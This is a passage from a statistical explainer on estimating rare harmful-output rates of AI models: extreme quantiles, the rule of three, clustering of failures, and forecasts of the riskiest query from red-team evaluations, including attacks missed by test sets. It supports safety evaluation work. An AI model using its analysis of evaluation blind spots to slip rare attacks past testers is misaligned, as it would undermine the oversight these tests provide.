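Moving to the 0.99 quantile has a similar effect, because only ten runs would exceed it. In the Gaussian example with a latent correlation of 0.5, those ten runs would come from about seven prompts. With so few, the Gaussian approximation becomes unreliable. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) replaces it with a distribution designed for extremes and finds the critical values by re-estimating the model on smaller subsamples.

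A correct autoregressive model can give a narrower band when runs have a real order and the test conditions change often. In the earlier comparison of two prompt types in random order, ordinary quantile regression would need about 66% more runs to match the autoregressive model. The advantage reverses when all the ordinary prompts come first, and the model doesn't suit ten answers to one prompt.

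## What can be said about quantiles beyond the data?

A thousand runs can't show what score only one run in a million would exceed. For every τ above 0.999, the sample τ-quantile of 1,000 scores is the highest score, so quantile regression without covariates gives the same estimate at τ = 0.9995 and τ = 0.999999. With covariates, it fits a line that passes through a few of the highest runs and lies above the rest.

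How far the highest observed score typically falls below a more extreme quantile depends on the shape of the tail. For Gaussian scores, the highest of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the one-in-a-million level is 4.8. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the one-in-a-thousand level is 5.9 standard deviations above the mean, but the one-in-a-million level is about 60. To estimate levels this far beyond the data, an evaluator has to assume something about the tail's shape.

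### When only a few exceedances remain

The normal approximation behind the usual error bands fails sooner than that. Suppose runs are independent and the chance of a score above y is proportional to 1/y³. The table shows where 95% of estimates from 1,000 runs would fall, relative to the true quantile.

| Quantile | Expected exceedances | Actual range of estimates | Range under the normal approximation |
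|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | −8% to +10% | ±9% |
| 0.99 | 10 | −16% to +28% | ±21% |
| 0.995 | 5 | −21% to +46% | ±29% |
| 0.999 | 1 | −35% to +241% | ±65% |

Scores become sparser further up, so an estimate can err much further upwards than downwards. The normal approximation is symmetric and misses this.

Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val's *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* gives a rule of thumb for regressions. The evaluator divides the expected number of exceedances, n(1 − τ), by the number of coefficients. If the ratio is below about 20 to 40, *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of maxima and other rare values, may describe the error in the estimates better than the normal approximation. A regression of 1,000 harm scores on prompt type and token budget has three coefficients, including the intercept, so at τ = 0.95 the ratio is only about 17.

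Rare test conditions need more caution. If 2% of the runs use a particular attack, only about one of the 50 exceedances will involve it. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val found a similar problem in data on very low birthweights. Conventional intervals were usually no more than 15% narrower than theirs, but they were only half as wide for the effect of having no prenatal care, which applied to 1.9% of the mothers.

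Their preferred method works out the error from smaller samples. For the 0.995 quantile of 1,000 runs without covariates, it would go as follows:

1. Estimate the 0.995 quantile and a less extreme one, such as the 0.989 quantile. The gap between them serves as the unit for measuring errors.
2. Draw many subsamples of 100 runs. Five exceedances out of 100 correspond to the 0.95 quantile, so estimate that quantile in each subsample.
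3. Calculate how far each estimate lies from the 0.95 quantile of all 1,000 runs, which is much more precise because it has 50 exceedances. Divide this error by a similar gap between two quantiles of the subsample.
4. Use the distribution of these scaled errors to build an interval around the 0.995 quantile.

The ordinary bootstrap fails this far into the tail. For example, about 63% of resamples contain the highest original score and therefore have the same maximum. In simulations with 500 independent observations and seven coefficients, the new method's 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Conventional intervals contained it too rarely when the errors had heavy tails.

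When the runs form a sequence, the theory requires a stationary series whose dependence fades quickly and whose extreme values don't cluster. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016) explain in *Extremal Quantile Regression* that the estimates then behave as if the observations were independent. In their example, a second large market crash must not be likely right after the first. Several answers to one dangerous prompt would clearly violate the condition against clustering.

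Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val's proof that their subsampling method works requires the chance of two nearby exceedances to be at most a fixed multiple of the squared chance of one. Even Gaussian AR(1) scores don't strictly meet this condition. For φ = 0.5 and neighbouring runs, the multiple is about 5 at the 0.95 quantile, 13 at 0.99 and 50 at 0.999, and it keeps growing at more extreme quantiles. They conjecture that the method works under weaker conditions but don't prove it.

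These intervals still describe quantiles near the edge of the data. To go beyond the edge, *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) extrapolates from less extreme quantiles. If the chance of a score above y is proportional to y^(−α), then

Q(τ) = Q(τ₀) × [(1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

where Q(τ₀) is a quantile that the data can estimate. Suppose the 0.95 quantile is 10 and α is 3. The one-in-a-million event is 50,000 times rarer than an exceedance of that quantile, so its level is 50,000^(1/3), or about 37, times higher. But 50 exceedances determine α only roughly, and the 95% interval for the extrapolated level would run from about 135 to 1,000. Even this wide interval assumes that the same power law holds all the way out.

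### What a clean test shows

An evaluator can avoid assumptions about the tail by settling for an upper limit. Suppose none of n independent runs reaches a harm score fixed in advance. If the true chance of reaching it is p, a clean test has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. After 1,000 clean runs, the limit is about 0.3%. (The Bayesian interval of Bowyer and colleagues reaches 0.37% because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at the upper end instead of 5%.)

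Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean the risk is zero. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 trials with no events bound the rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%.

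Common safety tests are too small to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a system with this rate would pass all 313 StrongREJECT requests 73% of the time. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and passing all of them gives an upper limit of 0.14% on the failure rate.

The highest score from 1,000 independent runs has a 95% chance of exceeding the true 0.997 quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. An evaluator can therefore use that score as an upper limit for the 0.997 quantile with 95% confidence, but not for the 0.999 quantile.

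Measuring a rare rate takes even more runs than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that plain sampling needs about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million. Eshra and colleagues reduce the number of runs by estimating the rate in stages. If one response in ten reaches a first severity level, and one in ten of those reaches a second, the chance of reaching the second is one in 100. After four such stages, the chance is one in 10,000. At each stage, they generate new prompts by slightly changing those that have already reached the current level. This makes the prompts within a stage correlated, so the estimate is less precise than the number of prompts suggests. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in deployment.

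Dependence also weakens the 3/n limit. Suppose 1,000 clean runs consist of ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and a prompt either always or never produces a failure. The evaluator has only 100 independent observations, so the limit is 3%, not 0.3%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) similarly warns against treating invoices from one supplier's template as independent trials.

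### The extremal index

The *extremal index* θ measures how strongly exceedances arrive in groups. It lies between 0 and 1, and Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, describe its usual interpretation as one divided by the average size of a group. If exceedances typically come in pairs, θ is 0.5. For a high threshold in a long stationary series, the chance of seeing no exceedance in n runs is approximately

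(1 − p)^(nθ)

where p is the chance that a single run is an exceedance. For this purpose, n dependent runs are therefore worth nθ independent ones.

Suppose a deployment has 1,000 runs, each with a 0.001 chance of failure. The expected number of failures is one regardless of how the runs depend on each other, but the chance of at least one failure depends on θ.

| θ | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures | Average number if there are any |
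|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1 | 10.5 |

Grouping the same number of failures into fewer occasions lowers the chance of any failure. This helps if the first failure would do most of the damage. Grouping makes matters worse if several failures together do much more harm than the same number spread out, for instance by giving one user every step of an attack.

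Grouping also makes a clean test less informative. With θ = 0.5, a test of 1,000 runs would miss the problem 61% of the time, compared with 37% under independence. The upper limit after a clean test becomes 3/(nθ), or 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

In the earlier worked example with 100 prompts and ten answers to each, 50 answers exceeded the 0.95 quantile, and they came from 25 prompts. That is an average of two per affected prompt, which corresponds to θ = 0.5 at that level. The value of θ may differ further into the tail, and a test without failures gives no direct information about it there. The evaluator can still count the prompts that produced no failures. If all 100 produced none, the 95% upper limit on the share of prompts that produce a failure within ten answers is 3%. The failure rate per answer cannot exceed that share, so the same limit applies to it.

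For AR(1) series, the index depends on the innovations. If they are Gaussian, Buriticá and colleagues give θ = 1, so extreme values eventually stop grouping. If the innovations have heavy tails with index α and φ is positive, *Estimation of cluster functionals for regularly varying time series* (2021) gives

θ = 1 − φ^α.

An exceedance far into the tail is followed by another with probability φ^α, so the extremal index, 1 − φ^α, is the probability that an exceedance is the last in its group. For α = 3, the index is 0.875 when φ = 0.5. It falls to 0.27 when φ = 0.9, so groups contain almost four exceedances on average.

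The Gaussian value of 1 can be misleading at the levels evaluators use. *Bayesian Uncertainty Management in Temporal Dependence of Extremes* (2015) points out that a correlated Gaussian AR(1) series still shows dependence at any finite threshold. For φ = 0.9, even at the 0.999 quantile, the chance that the run after an exceedance falls below the threshold is only about 0.56.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

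Jones and colleagues try to estimate risks that are too rare to appear in a test. They use each query's elicitation probability p, which is informative even if the query never produces a harmful output during testing. A query with p = 1 in 10,000 will probably pass a single trial, but it is more likely to fail than one with p = 1 in a billion.

Their target is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, which approximates the highest value among n deployment queries. They convert each probability to a score,

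ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that, in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

The forecast has three steps:

1. Take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, and estimate the share of queries above each one from its rank.
2. Fit a and b by least squares.
3. Set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

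The conversion keeps every forecast between 0 and 1, whereas a straight line fitted to the raw probabilities could go above 1. In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−4), so the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the converted values follow a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

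| One query in | Elicitation probability at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

With 1,000 evaluation queries, the top two rows would come from the data and the others from extrapolation. The slope is uncertain because it depends on ten values. Even an efficient estimate would have a standard error of about 32%, and changing the slope by that much moves the last row to between roughly 1 in 200 and 1 in 24.

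Extreme value theory gives some support to the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three types of distribution, and one of them, the Gumbel, implies a straight tail. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with other scaling laws for language models that ψ should be of this type, but the data still have to support this assumption.

### How accurate the forecasts were

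To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 misuse topics. They measured the probability that each query would produce one particular harmful text, then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the straight line with a log-normal baseline, which fits a Gaussian distribution to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest ones.

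The straight line had an average absolute error of 1.7 in the base-10 logarithm of the probability, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. These errors correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. The straight line underestimated the true probability in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. This difference is important because underestimates give false reassurance.

The average hides very uneven performance. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must then have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, in logarithmic terms, to produce an overall error of 1.7. The method also needs a reasonably large evaluation set, as these average logarithmic errors show:

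| Evaluation queries | Deployment queries | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.37 | 2.26 |

With 100 queries, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, and the straight line has almost no advantage. With 1,000 queries, they are the top hundredth and give more information about the extreme tail.

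Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, using the probability of a single keyword. The average logarithmic error was 0.8, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. They made a third forecast, of the chance of at least one harmful output when every query gets one answer. The error was 1.3, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. This chance can be high even if no query is especially dangerous. For example, 500,000 queries with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 each would produce at least one harmful output 99% of the time.

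A smaller experiment measured harmful answers more realistically by sampling 100 to 500 answers to each query and checking them for a keyword. The average logarithmic error for the highest probability was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation set. But this experiment covered at most 10,000 deployment queries and only topics on which the model wasn't already easy to exploit.

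In another test, a model answered multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, under different standing instructions. Where no instruction in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the straight-line fit had a logarithmic error of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods performed about equally well on averages over random sets of questions.

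All these tests assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues generated each misuse query separately from the same instructions, so independence was a reasonable assumption, but real users copy successful prompts from one another and adapt them after a refusal. The tests also extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, much less than going from a thousand test queries to billions in deployment. Jones and colleagues add that their forecasts lack uncertainty estimates and depend on which queries happen to be in the evaluation set.

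### Predicting the worst unseen query

Angell and colleagues use their importance-sampling estimates of harm probabilities for a similar forecast. For n new queries, they estimate the chance that at least one has a harm probability above a threshold t:

1 − F(t)^n

where F(t) is the share of evaluation queries at or below t. The power n comes from treating the new queries as independent draws. If they arrive in groups, nθ should replace n, and the original formula overstates the chance of passing a high threshold.

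This forecast doesn't extrapolate the tail. F(t) equals 1 above the highest probability in the evaluation set, so the forecast chance of exceeding that probability is zero, even for a billion queries.

To test the formula, Angell and colleagues took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of all the rewordings to evaluation and the other 70% to deployment. They report that the forecasts were accurate at different thresholds, but they don't describe keeping rewordings of the same request together. If the program assigned each rewording separately, a typical request had seven or eight rewordings in the evaluation set and the other 17 or 18 in the deployment set, and the chance that all 309 requests had rewordings in both sets is about 96%.

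The "unseen" queries were therefore almost certainly new wordings of requests that the evaluation already covered. Suppose one request were far more dangerous than the rest in every wording. A random split of the rewordings would leave that request out of the evaluation set about once in 7,500 splits, whereas a split that kept all wordings of a request together would leave it out 70% of the time. The test supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already evaluated, but it provides little evidence about new requests.

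### Groups that the evaluation misses

Missing a dangerous group can make a forecast badly wrong even if the rest of the tail is regular. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the errors of the straight-line method into several parts, one of which usually makes forecasts too high. The method places the highest of 1,000 scores at the one-in-1,001 level, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, that score is about 1.8 times rarer, so the fitted line is too steep. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

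A second part depends on whether the tail curves up or down. A third appears when deployment includes a rare, high-risk kind of query that the evaluation set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts would have an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 would have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

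Schwarzer and Niekum also tested real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Real prompts vary more in topic and style than queries written from one set of instructions, so a small sample is more likely to miss a dangerous kind of prompt.

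Dependence between requests makes such gaps more likely. Suppose a dangerous kind of request accounts for 0.3% of all requests. An evaluation set of 1,000 independent requests would miss it 5% of the time. If the 1,000 requests were instead 25 rewordings of each of 40 independent requests, the set would miss it 89% of the time. The evaluator can't detect this from the fit of the line, because the line is fitted only to the requests in the set.

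Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that its highest risk scores lie closer to the straight line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a test where a small model had to keep a password secret. But the training requires examples of the rare attacks, so it can't deal with a kind of attack nobody has collected.

Holding out whole requests, users or types of attack tests any forecast more strictly than holding out randomly chosen queries. If the forecast fails on the held-out groups, the evaluator needs more groups rather than more queries from the existing ones.
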